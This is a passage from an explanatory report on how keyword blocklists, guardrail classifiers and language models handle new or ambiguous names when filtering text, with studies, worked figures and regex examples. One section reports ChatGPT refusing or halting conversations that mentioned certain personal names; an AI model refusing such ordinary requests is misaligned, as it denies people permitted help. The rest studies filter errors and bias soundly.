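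The text consisted of sentences that mention people's gender or origin, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. All four filters had passed 257,210 of these sentences. The researchers gave them to three guardrails, which are models that developers use to judge whether a user's message or a model's reply is safe. The three were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge. Depending on the guardrail, between 3,921 (1.5%) and 10,800 (4.2%) of the sentences were classed as unsafe.

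Many of these sentences were of kinds the filters were not meant to catch. Of the sentences that Llama-Guard flagged, 34.7% fell under intellectual property and 33.9% under privacy. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent illegal acts (24.0%) and politically sensitive topics (22.8%). Nobody would expect a list of slurs to contain the words in someone's home address, so it would be unfair to call these failures of the list. They are still misses for an operator who expected the filters to remove harmful text in general.

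The study includes a one-sentence advertisement for cannabis sweets that consists almost entirely of product names. None of the four filters flagged it, while Llama-Guard and MD-Judge both classified it as unsafe. A developer could add these brands to a list, but the list would still miss similar advertisements from shops that sell different ones.

The MD-Judge results come closer to showing genuine misses. About 75% of the sentences it flagged, 2,948 in all, were in its representation and toxicity category, which HateBase and the two classifiers also target. These were about 1.1% of the sentences that had passed every filter.

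But guardrails are models too, and they can flag sentences wrongly. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from training data. They would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged and 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 sentences that no filter had caught. If the students would also have kept 91.3% of these, only about 340 to 940 per guardrail would count as misses by their judgment.

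This is only a rough indication. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions. The students' task also differed from that of the guardrails, since a reader can recognise a sentence as a drug advertisement and still see no need to remove it from training data.

The guardrails didn't agree well with one another either. Stranisci and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60, but Llama-Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. An operator who used Llama-Guard to identify a filter's misses would therefore count a rather different set of sentences from one who used Qwen3Guard.

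The same study shows how much a filter's results depend on the words its list's author included. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, HateBase flagged 3.5% of those mentioning transgender people and 5.7% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). The researchers attribute the lower rate to the list's lack of vocabulary aimed at transgender people, so it was probably missing abuse of them. The Shutterstock list over-blocked the same group, flagging 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, because it matches sexual vocabulary regardless of context.

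### Catching a document and catching a name

All of these tests counted documents, posts or sentences rather than names, and a filter can catch a document even if the new name in it isn't on the list. Suppose 100 new papers each describe a different newly discovered virus, and every paper also contains "viral assembly" and "nucleotide substitution model", which are both on the biology list. The filter would catch all 100 papers, so its recall for documents would be 100%, but its recall for names would be zero because the list contains none of the 100 virus names.

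The filter used by O'Brien and colleagues removes whole papers, so it can remove a virus's name without having that name on its list. A filter that deletes only the matching words would leave the name in place.

Document recall also depends heavily on length. Imagine a sensitive paper of 5,000 words in which 50 listed terms are scattered at random, and a filter that requires two matches, as the biology filter does. The number of matches in a passage then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often randomly scattered events fall within a given stretch. If a passage contains m matches on average, the chance that it contains at least two is:

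1 − e^(−m) · (1 + m)

| Text that the filter reads | Average number of matches (m) | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper, 5,000 words | 50 | almost 100% |
| Abstract, 200 words | 2 | about 59% |
| One sentence, 20 words | 0.2 | about 2% |

All three rows have the same subject, list and density of listed terms. Terms cluster more than this in real texts, and an operator could require just one match for short texts, which would raise the last figure to about 18%. Even so, a list that almost never misses a scientific paper could easily miss most chat messages about that paper.

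This explains much of the difference between the results. The biology test used papers and rewritten papers full of the vocabulary from which Llama had built the list. The AI list had a similar advantage, because its terms were chosen to suit the documents it was tested on. Reddit posts give a filter less to match, and the people who write them assume that readers already know the subject. The guardrail study used single sentences and did not establish how many were harmful in total, so its figures of 1.5% to 4.2% are shares of the text that got through. They don't measure recall, because a filter that missed every harmful sentence in a mostly harmless collection could produce the same percentages.

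### How old were the lists?

A test can reveal misses caused by new names only if the text is newer than the list.

| Test | Text | Was it newer than the list? |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Papers from the collection that supplied the terms | No |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents used to design the list | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026 | Little or none of it |
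| Stranisci and colleagues | A web crawl from August 2024 | In part |

The two tests with the best recall figures, one of which is only a target, therefore don't measure how the lists' recall changes over time. O'Brien and colleagues describe no test of the biology list on later papers. It could do just as well on papers from 2027, because virologists will still use much of the same laboratory vocabulary, or it could do noticeably worse.

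The keyword list in the Reddit study missed around 70% of the posts, even though it was about as up to date as a list can be. The researchers chose the vocabulary for a collection they were about to study, and they included recent slang. New names can't account for much of what the list missed, and a monthly update would hardly have helped, because most of the missed posts contained no word suitable for a list.

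Only the web crawl was clearly more recent than the word lists run on it. The slur list dates from a 2017 study, and developers were already using the sexual vocabulary list by 2020. But a 2024 crawl also picks up pages written many years earlier, and Stranisci and colleagues didn't sort the missed sentences by date or by the age of the words in them. Some of the 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge flagged for representation and toxicity may contain insults coined after 2017, while others may contain old insults that nobody had listed, or no insulting word at all.

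## Can a list be extended fast enough, and at what cost?

Maintainers can extend a blocklist by copying new names from a register, asking a language model to suggest names, writing patterns that match names nobody has issued yet, or describing a whole class of things without naming its members. These methods all catch things that a hand-written list would miss, but they also match some harmless text. If a new entry is a short name or an ordinary word, the extra false alarms can easily outnumber the extra catches.

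### Copying new names from a register

Some blocklists already change faster than most companies could manage. UT1 is a set of web address lists that schools use to control internet access. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), Fabrice Prigent updates it two or three times a week, and its list of adult sites alone has about 3.7 million records. People send in some of the addresses, and programs find others through search engines, known indexes and sites already on the list.

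The quarterly list in the earlier example lacked 50 names on average. On UT1's schedule it would lack about 21, nearly all because the maintainer hasn't noticed them yet. UT1's automatic searching therefore probably helps more than a fourth update each week would.

A register shortens the same delay, because the maintainer no longer has to come across each name by chance. If a program copies the register every night, the remaining delay is the time between people starting to use a name and the register recording it, which copying more often can't reduce. For example, a new drug has to reach a laboratory before anyone can report it to the EU's drugs agency.

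A register also tends to hold official names, so the maintainer still has to find nicknames and short forms. Some fields have no suitable register. Hugging Face's catalogue, for example, covers models that people can download, but a company that only sells access to a model has no reason to list it there.

Updating a list doesn't affect text that has already passed the filter. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* applied UT1 to a web crawl from November and December 2021. If Prigent added a site the following spring, its pages would still count as acceptable in that version of the collection unless someone ran the filter again. A company can rescan its own archive after every update but can't recall documents it has already sent out.

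### Asking a language model for names

A language model has learned from far more text than any maintainer could read, so it can suggest names that the maintainer has never met. Carpenter and Altman (2023), in *Using GPT-3 to Build a Lexicon of Drugs of Abuse Synonyms*, tested this with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They wanted to find social media posts about drug abuse, where people use slang, brand names and a lot of misspellings. Their program worked as follows:

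1. Pick three known synonyms for a drug at random from RedMed, an existing lexicon built with the help of Reddit comments.
2. Put them in a numbered list headed "ways to say" and the drug's name, and let GPT-3 continue the list.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times for each drug.
4. Discard any suggestion that is the standard name of a different drug.
5. Search Google for each remaining term, alone and with "pill", "drug" or "slang" added, and keep it only if the drug's name appears in one of the top ten results.

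People with experience in drug research then checked the suggestions for two drugs by hand. For alprazolam, an anti-anxiety drug sold as Xanax, GPT-3 produced 1,019 different terms, of which 269 were real synonyms. RedMed lacked 221 of those. For the opioid fentanyl, 314 of 1,428 terms were real synonyms.

| Terms kept | Alprazolam precision | Alprazolam recall | Fentanyl precision | Fentanyl recall |
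|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything GPT-3 suggested | 26.4% | 100% | 22.0% | 100% |
| After steps 4 and 5 | 69.8% | 85.9% | 56.8% | 79.3% |
| The same, without terms suggested only once | 85.9% | 43.1% | 77.0% | 39.5% |

Recall here means the share of GPT-3's own correct suggestions that survived, so the first row is 100%. It leaves out names that people use but GPT-3 never suggested. There were probably many of these, by the Good–Turing reasoning, because 137 of the 269 real alprazolam synonyms came up only once in 1,000 rounds.

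Carpenter and Altman used the version in the second row for their full lexicon of 98 drugs, which averages 141 terms per drug. If the precision for fentanyl holds for the other drugs, about 6,000 of the roughly 13,800 entries are wrong. They accepted wrong entries because a person or another program can discard irrelevant posts later, but nobody can search all of social media for the posts that the lexicon missed.

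A filter that used this lexicon could also be wrong far more often than the 30% of wrong alprazolam entries would suggest, because the checkers counted a term as real if they found even one person using it for the drug. "Bars" qualified, although most people who write it mean pubs or metal rods.

The method finds names that already exist, but it doesn't keep a list current. This version of GPT-3 finished training in late 2019 and had no information about anything later. Even if it had produced a future slang term, the Google check would have rejected it because nobody was using the term yet. Carpenter and Altman suggest including recent examples in the prompt, which would help, but someone would have to find those examples first.

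*Pharmacovigilance in the digital age*, a later review of research on social media and drugs, calls such lexicons a useful starting point but says they usually cover few drugs and often haven't been thoroughly evaluated. A maintainer who wants current terms could have a model extract them from this month's papers, as O'Brien and colleagues did with older papers for their biology list. Someone would still need to check the results, because that list had low precision.

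### Patterns for identifiers that don't exist yet

If an organisation issues identifiers in a fixed format, one pattern can catch all of them, including future ones. A CVE number has the letters "CVE", a year and a serial number of at least four digits, joined by hyphens, as in CVE-2026-63030. Programmers would write the pattern like this:

`CVE-\d{4}-\d{4,}`

Here `\d{4}` means four digits and `\d{4,}` means four or more. This one line matches every existing CVE number and will match next month's without an update.

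A pattern works until somebody changes the format. Before 2014, the serial number in a CVE identifier always had exactly four digits, and a whole-word pattern written for that format will miss CVE-2026-63030. If the pattern doesn't require a word boundary, it will match everything except the last digit, and a filter that deletes matches will leave a stray "0" in the text. Each year has only 9,999 four-digit serial numbers, so the old whole-word pattern would miss about nine in ten of the records that Epoch AI counted for 2026.

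CAS gives the format of its registry numbers for chemicals as two to seven digits, then two digits, then a single check digit, with hyphens between the groups:

`\d{2,7}-\d{2}-\d`

The format has room for about a billion numbers, and CAS has so far registered a little over 300 million substances, so the pattern covers many years of future ones. But plenty of other strings have the same shape, including part numbers and some dates. The check digit helps to separate them. To calculate it, take the digits before the last hyphen and, starting from the right, multiply the first by 1, the second by 2 and so on. Then add up the results. The last digit of the total should equal the check digit. For water, 7732-18-5, this gives:

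8·1 + 1·2 + 2·3 + 3·4 + 7·5 + 7·6 = 105

The total ends in 5, so the number is valid. A filter can run the same test on everything the pattern matches. The date 2026-10-7 matches the pattern, but its total is 40, so the last digit would have to be 0, not 7, and the filter can ignore it. The date 2026-11-1 has a total of 41, so it passes and the filter would mistake it for a chemical's number. Since the check digit has ten possible values, about one in ten unrelated strings will pass by chance.

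The test also causes a few misses. If someone swaps two digits in the number for water and types 7723-18-5, the total is 104, which ends in 4 and doesn't match the check digit, 5. A filter that requires a valid check digit lets this number through, although a chemist might well see what the writer meant.

A larger limitation is that CAS assigns numbers in order, so the digits don't distinguish water from a nerve agent. A company that wants to remove every ingredient from a secret recipe can use the number pattern, but an operator who wants to catch only dangerous chemicals has to list each one's number and keep the list up to date. CVE numbers likewise don't identify the product that has the flaw.

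Patterns work best on registry numbers, since the issuing body has good reasons to keep its format stable. Companies don't have to name their products consistently. OpenAI kept "GPT" and a number in the name GPT-6 Astra, but it could have dropped both.

### Describing the class instead of its members

Lawmakers have the same problem with new drugs, and some have responded by banning whole families. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 names many drugs individually but covers others with generic definitions, which describe a core molecular structure and the variations on it that are also covered. In January 2025 the act gained a generic definition for nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids. It covers any new nitazene that fits the definition as soon as it is made, even if the drug has no name yet.

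A definition like this doesn't work in a keyword filter, because it applies to a molecule and the filter has only text. If a message mentions a new brand of pill, someone has to find out what drug it contains, look up the drug's structure and compare that with the definition. Drug names are sometimes a shortcut, because related medicines often share an ending. Searching for "-azepam" catches diazepam and lorazepam, but it misses alprazolam, which belongs to the same family.

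Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 is broader still. It covers any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect, apart from exemptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. Even courts have found this hard to apply. In 2017 English courts disagreed about whether laughing gas was an exempt medicine, and the Court of Appeal then ruled that canisters sold for recreation were not.

The US privacy rule for health records, issued under HIPAA, combines a list with a definition. One of its two methods for making records anonymous requires a hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier. The first 17 include names, telephone numbers and medical record numbers, and pattern matching can find some of these quite well. The last is "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", which covers identifiers that the first 17 leave out.

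Official guidance on the rule gives the example of a patient whose occupation is recorded as "current President of State University". That phrase identifies one person, while "current student at State University" could describe thousands. Recognizing the difference requires knowing that a university has one president at a time, which can't be learned from the spelling of the words. Adding "president" to a blocklist would also work poorly, because it would catch mentions of heads of state and club presidents.

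In all of these cases, whether something belongs to the class depends on facts about the thing itself, such as its structure, its effects or how many people fit the description. String matching uses only the characters on the page, so a person, or a classifier that reads a written policy, has to decide. A system that relies on either is no longer just a keyword filter. A class definition can still help a blocklist's maintainer decide which new names to add, but only after the maintainer has heard of them.

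### When the new entry is also an ordinary word

The best-known case of over-blocking dates from April 1996, when the internet provider AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts. The filter matched substrings, and the town's name contains a vulgar word. People still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

Whole-word matching would have stopped filters from blocking "Scunthorpe", but it doesn't help when the harmless word and the listed word are identical. In 2006 a man in Manchester found that his emails to the council about a planning application had not arrived because he had used "erection" to mean a building. A Canadian history magazine called *The Beaver* changed its name in 2010, after 89 years, because filters kept blocking its emails.

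Adding entries in a hurry makes such mistakes more likely. In February 2018, Google quickly patched its shopping search after it showed results for weapons, and the patch also blocked searches for glue guns, Guns N' Roses and Burgundy wine, because "Burgundy" contains "gun". In July 2011, after claims that the former Chinese leader Jiang Zemin had died, searches in China for "Jiang" stopped working. The surname uses the same character as the word for river, so searches about the Yangtze also failed. A maintainer who adds a new name on the day it appears similarly has little time to find out what else the name means.

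An operator can put known false alarms on an allowlist. The New Zealand town of Whakatāne did this in 2008, when the filter on its free wireless service blocked searches for the town's name. But an allowlist, like a blocklist, contains only what somebody has thought of, and it has to grow whenever the blocklist does.

### One ambiguous entry, worked through

AI model names such as "Fable" and "Astra" pose the same difficulty. The number of harmless documents such an entry catches depends on the text being filtered. Suppose, using invented counts, that the earlier filter reads 1,000 documents, 100 of them sensitive, and catches 60 of the sensitive ones along with 20 harmless ones. The maintainer adds "fable", and the filter catches 15 more sensitive documents. The new entry also catches 2 more harmless documents at a software company, but 200 more harmless ones at a publisher of children's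 books.

| | Before | "Fable" added, software company | "Fable" added, publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents caught | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Harmless documents caught | 20 | 22 | 220 |
| Recall | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Precision | 75% | 77% | 25% |

Recall rises by the same amount in both places. At the software company precision rises too, because 15 of the 17 newly caught documents (88%) are sensitive, a larger share than among the documents the filter already caught. At the publisher only 15 of the 215 newly caught documents (7%) are sensitive, and precision falls to 25%. Adding an entry lowers precision whenever the share of sensitive documents is smaller among the newly caught documents than among those the filter already caught.

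The publisher's reviewers now have 295 documents to read instead of 80. The extra reading may be worth it if a single miss could cause serious harm. But if the filter blocks documents automatically, the publisher loses access to another 200 harmless ones, and its staff will probably ask someone to switch the filter off.

The maintainer could require a second word, such as "Claude" or "model", in the same document. Most of the fairy tales would then pass the filter, but so would a short message like "Fable finished the migration overnight". Matching only the capitalised form would still flag unrelated text, because book titles and the first words of sentences also have capitals.

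### Names that stopped ChatGPT

Many people can share a full personal name, even though it looks more specific than "fable". In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT refused to answer or stopped when a conversation involved the name "David Mayer". CCM's *Why Do Some Names Cause ChatGPT to Crash?* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI said one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the names and that it was working on a fix. By 5 December "David Mayer" worked again, but the other names still caused trouble.

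CCM's account of OpenAI's explanation doesn't include how the tool worked, but a blocklist of names checked against ChatGPT's answers would behave this way. Some of the entries may have been deliberate. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over false statements ChatGPT made about him, so the company had a reason to stop the model from writing about him. But a rule based on the name alone would also affect every other Brian Hood, and anyone who asked ChatGPT to summarise an email from one.

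### Whose text disappears from training data

If a filter wrongly removes a web page from training data, the page's author will almost certainly never find out, let alone complain as the sender of a wrongly blocked email might. Researchers therefore have to look for these errors themselves.

The most closely studied case is C4, a collection of web text that Google engineers built for training language models. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* explains that the engineers dropped every page that contained any of more than 400 listed words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was originally written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Over-blocking does little harm in autocomplete, because a user who gets no suggestion can finish typing the word, but in C4 a single match removed a whole page.

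Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 removed documents and had a program sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, health, law and politics. This suggests a lot of over-blocking, though the list may have been right to remove some of the remaining 69%, because it was also meant to catch hateful and abusive text.

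They then used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each document was written in.

| Variety of English | Share of documents the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The differences are large, but the labels are uncertain. The model learned to recognise the varieties from 60 million tweets, and it may have classified some pages as African American English partly because they contained slang that was also on the list. The list also wasn't the main reason C4 has so little of this variety. It made up 0.07% of the documents after filtering and, judging from the removal rates, only about 0.11% before.

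The blocklist was also especially likely to remove pages that mention sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. Most of the sample was material the engineers wanted to remove, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web text for training.

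Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested the same list, which they call the Shutterstock lexicon, on sentences from a 2024 web crawl that mention people with known biographies. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, compared with 3% for women and 1.6% for men from post-colonial backgrounds. These rates are much lower than those for C4, partly because this test removed single sentences instead of whole pages.

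Some of the difference between women and men comes from filters removing sexual content as intended. Across the word lists and classifiers in the study, "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed. But the Shutterstock list's most frequent matches include "dick", and because the sentences name people, some of those matches were presumably men called Dick. HateBase, the list of slurs, removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, yet one of its five most frequent matches was "married to", which is common in harmless biographies.

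## Do trained models recognise names newer than their training data?

A language model can sometimes recognise a name coined after its training ended, because it also uses the rest of the sentence. It can still fail, because it may not notice that a word is a name, or may notice the name without knowing that it belongs to something sensitive. A filter built on the model lets the text through in both cases, but the two failures need different remedies.

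### What a model has to go on

Language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a word outside that vocabulary is split into several pieces. Pieces like "doom" and "scrolling" hint at the meaning of "doomscrolling" (spending too long reading bad news online), but "Nor" and "vane" give no clue to what "Norvane", a name invented for this example, refers to.

Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024), in *NEO-BENCH*, studied 2,505 English neologisms, or newly coined words and phrases, most of which emerged between 2020 and 2023. The tokenizer of Meta's LLaMA model split words for new concepts into pieces averaging 2.36 characters, and old words with new meanings into pieces averaging 3.24. Shorter pieces are less likely to be meaningful parts of words.

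The form of a name also gives clues to its meaning. A capital letter followed by a number suggests a product, and a model trained before GPT-6 existed would probably treat the name as referring to the successor to GPT-5. The surrounding sentence may narrow the meaning further, and sometimes the text includes a definition.

The table shows what one would expect a model to make of three invented sentences.

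| Sentence | Clues | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| "We fine-tuned Norvane 2 on our support tickets." | "Fine-tuned" usually means giving an AI model further training | An AI model |
| "Norvane 2 was slow today." | A capital letter and a number | A name, but perhaps of a ferry or a printer |
| "Everyone preferred fable in the end." | Almost none | A kind of story |

The third sentence is the hardest because nothing in it looks unfamiliar. Zheng and colleagues measured how unexpected new words were to nine models by comparing each new word with 5,000 common words in the same place in a passage. Old words with new meanings were the least unexpected kind of neologism, yet models defined and translated them correctly least often. A filter that sent only unfamiliar-looking words for review would let "fable" through.

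### Finding the name

Named-entity recognition programs, which mark the names in a text, used to do badly on unfamiliar names. *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition*, by Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues, describes a 2017 contest between seven such programs. The organisers supplied 1,000 tweets for training and excluded from the test any text containing a name marked in those tweets. That left 1,287 documents from Reddit, Twitter and Stack Exchange, with 1,070 mentions of people, places, companies, products, creative works and groups.

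They scored the systems by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

The best system reached 41.86% and the worst 26.30%. The winning team's paper, *A Multi-task Approach for Named Entity Recognition in Social Media Data* (2019), appears to report 57.54% precision and 32.90% recall, which would mean the system missed about two names in three. Some of those misses wouldn't matter to a filter, because the organisers also counted a name as missed if the system got its type wrong, for example by marking a company as a person.

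Systems had trouble with names containing ordinary words, such as the film title "Rogue One", and some marked only "Andrew" in "Andrew Little". They also made the opposite mistake of marking the word "swift" as a name, probably because their training data mentioned Taylor Swift so often. Even experts find it hard to spot the name in a tweet quoted by Derczynski and colleagues, "so.. kktny in 30 mins?!", where "kktny" stands for the television series *Kourtney and Kim Take New York*.

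By 2019 the best F1 on this test had risen to 49.59%, according to *Early Discovery of Emerging Entities in Microblogs* (2019), compared with 93.18% on a standard test of names in news articles. The paper points out that the contest counted any name missing from particular older data as emerging, so even "iPhone" could qualify. Current language models have probably read many of the contest's names during training, so a high score today would be weak evidence that they recognise names coined this month.

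### Knowing what a new word means

Zheng and colleagues removed names of people, companies and products when they collected their neologisms, so NEO-BENCH tests new vocabulary in general. In one experiment, they had five systems, including GPT-4 and Google Translate, translate 100 English sentences containing neologisms into Chinese. The systems translated 34% to 47% of the sentences correctly. When the researchers replaced each neologism with a common word that fitted the sentence, this rose to 67% to 73%.

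A model's wrong guess can hide a safety problem. Customers order an "angel shot" as a code to tell the bartender that they aren't safe and need help, but one model in the study described it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream.

Later models still have trouble when they see a new term alone. In *CNeo-Bench*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to define 4,759 Chinese neologisms without context. Most models got fewer than 40% right. The table gives results for three of the strongest: GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, and two models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The last two columns cover only the 850 old words with new meanings, such as the term for "fish farming", which now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once.

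| Model | Defines a term shown alone, all terms | Defines an old word with a new meaning, shown alone | Finds the new meaning among four sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 50.89% | 54.94% | 96.46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.26% | 55.65% | 95.75% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 67.74% | 67.06% | 97.76% |

The last column shows how often the model picked, from four sentences containing the same word, the one that used it in the new sense. Guessing would give 25%, so the models clearly made good use of context. But the question revealed that the word had a new meaning and that exactly one sentence used it. A filter has neither piece of information when it processes a sentence like "Everyone preferred fable in the end".

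### Knowing that it is harmful

A model may define an expression correctly and still fail to detect that someone is using it to hurt another person. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested this in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, using 100 expressions common among children and young teenagers. "Let him cook", for example, can sincerely encourage someone playing a game or mock them. The study compared 24 users aged 11 to 14 with 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four AI models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3).

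404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’* reports the scores:

| Group | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young users | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |

The models did about as well as the parents. If that holds for each column, the models understood roughly two-thirds of the expressions but recognised only about a third of the risks. Explaining the slang would probably not have closed that gap, because the risk often depended on who was saying it to whom. The young users had an advantage because, according to 404 Media, Mehta recruited them from among her friends to help create the dataset. All four models are also well behind current ones.

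*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a new word changes a safety decision. Twenty models judged whether sentences were hateful, using 341 pairs of Reddit sentences from the NEO-BENCH data. The sentences in each pair were identical except that one contained a neologism and the other a more established word. Six models judged the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.44%, about 32 pairs, and Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google, in 2.94%.

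These changes include harmless sentences that a model began to call hateful, so not all of them are misses. Some may not be mistakes at all, because Zheng and colleagues say that their replacement words were not exact synonyms, so the meaning of a sentence could shift. Still, one unfamiliar word changed a noticeable minority of decisions, even though the models' training data overlapped with the period in which people coined the words.

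### Classifiers that meet later text

A classifier can learn to rely on the names and topics that were current when its training data was collected. Developers often miss this because they shuffle the data and set part of it aside for testing. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of comments on German news, explains that the training and test texts then come from the same period. If people spent that period arguing about one politician, his name will be in both sets, so the test score is a poor guide to how the classifier will do after the next election.

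Classifiers usually do worse on text written after their training data. According to *HALTT* (2026), earlier studies consistently found that the performance of hate-speech classifiers dropped sharply on text far in time from their training data. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) found a larger effect for datasets that covered a longer time or were collected by keyword, especially keywords tied to an event. A classifier trained on examples found with a blocklist may therefore share some of the list's blind spots. The same study found that large language models and more robust training data reduced the problem.

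Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested their models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. They suggest that models rely on older associations and miss newer ones. For example, "gammon" used to mean only ham but is now also a British political insult.

That may happen, but the fall in F1 isn't good evidence that GPT-4o missed more hateful posts. The mix of posts also changed, as the scores of a small model called FLAN-T5-small make clear. It caught no hateful posts in any year, apparently because it labelled everything harmless. If a share p of the posts is harmless, a model that does this has an F1 for harmless posts of:

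2p / (1 + p)

FLAN-T5-small scored 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, so the harmless share must have risen from about 50% to about 71%. With those shares, GPT-4o's published scores imply that it caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both years. Its precision fell from about 72% to 48%, mostly because hateful posts had become a smaller part of the sample. mT0-large, which the researchers used as an example of decline, also caught about the same share of hateful posts in both years, at 49%.

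The training cutoff can't explain GPT-4o's fall, because Di Bonaventura and colleagues list that cutoff as October 2023, which is after the last post.

### How much the training cutoff matters

A model can't have learned a name that first appeared after its training cutoff. It may also know very little about a name that appeared shortly before the cutoff, because little had been written about it by then. Zhao and colleagues attribute most failures on their hardest terms to too little exposure in training. A filter that relies on a model may therefore recognise a name that appeared only a few times in the training data little better than one that never appeared.

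NEO-BENCH found that models with later training cutoffs did better on neologisms. Four older models correctly defined only about 12% of the words on average, far fewer than the newer models. However, the newer models generally also had better training methods and more computing power. Size alone also helped, since the largest LLaMA-2 models defined more words correctly than the smallest. The translation systems still did worse on neologisms from before 2020 than on ordinary words, so a word's age was only part of the difficulty.

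Researchers also use "unseen" to mean different things. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) divides the names in its test of GPT-4o into those that occur in the task's training set and those that don't. Many names in the second group may still have appeared in GPT-4o's own training data, because OpenAI trained it on far more text than that set.

The same problem affects the Chinese test. Zhao and colleagues collected terms until January 2026, mainly from public wikis, dictionaries and other web pages, and kept only those that appeared in at least five posts on a large social platform. Some of the models had probably read many of the terms and their definitions during training, so their scores could be lower on terms they had not seen. But a filter usually reads a name in a sentence, which gives it more context than the models had when they saw a term alone. A cleaner test would use real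 names coined after each model's training cutoff, in the kinds of text a filter has to read.

### What a definition or a search result repairs

Extra information helps most when a model has noticed a name but doesn't know what it refers to. Zhao and colleagues took the 1,058 terms that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define and tested the models again with example sentences. With one sentence, the models defined 37% to 50% of the terms correctly, and with three, 53% to 67%. Another language model had written the sentences after reading the definitions, so they probably contained more clues than an ordinary message would.

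These were examples of use, not definitions. A definition would have made the test pointless, because the models could have copied it. That is closer to what happened when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered biology models a passage containing the answer, and the models did well.

Knowing a word's definition doesn't guarantee that a model will use it properly. NEO-BENCH tested whether GPT-4 could choose the neologism that fitted a passage, define it, and judge whether a definition was correct. GPT-4 passed all three tests for 64 of the 100 neologisms in the translation experiment, but it produced good translations of only 53% of the sentences containing them. For the 13 words it knew least about, the figure was 31%. A current model would probably do better, but a developer should still test the filter's decisions, not just whether the model can explain the name.

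Search helps much less when a model doesn't recognise a word as a name, because searching requires choosing which word to look up. A model that interprets "fable" as a kind of story has no reason to search for it. A definition in the text can both identify the word as a name and explain it, as in "Fable, Anthropic's new model".

If a company wants to catch mentions of an unannounced project, a web search for the project's name will return nothing useful, or something unrelated with the same name, so the company has to describe the project to the model. It could also put the name on a blocklist, but the description might help the model catch a sentence that refers to the project without naming it.

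## How well do models follow a general instruction to remove sensitive references?

A user can ask a language model to clean a document in two ways. An instruction such as "Remove 'GPT-6 Astra' and 'Fable'" lists the strings to look for, so, like a blocklist, it misses references that aren't listed. A general sanitisation instruction, such as "Remove anything that identifies the product", can cover new names, but the model has to decide what counts as identifying and find every instance.

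Suppose a hospital is trying out an AI assistant, the invented Norvane 2, and wants to share this note without revealing the product:

"The Norvane 2 trial starts on Monday. We picked it because no other assistant runs on the ward's old tablets. Please send questions to the norvane-pilot mailbox and keep N2 out of the newsletter."

Removing the string "Norvane 2" changes only the first sentence. Under the general instruction, the model should also remove the mailbox name and "N2". The remark about old tablets is harder to judge. Most readers couldn't identify the assistant from it, but a salesperson for a rival product might know which assistant runs on those tablets.

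A program can check whether a model followed the first kind of request by searching the output for the strings. For the second kind, someone has to check whether a reader can still identify the product.

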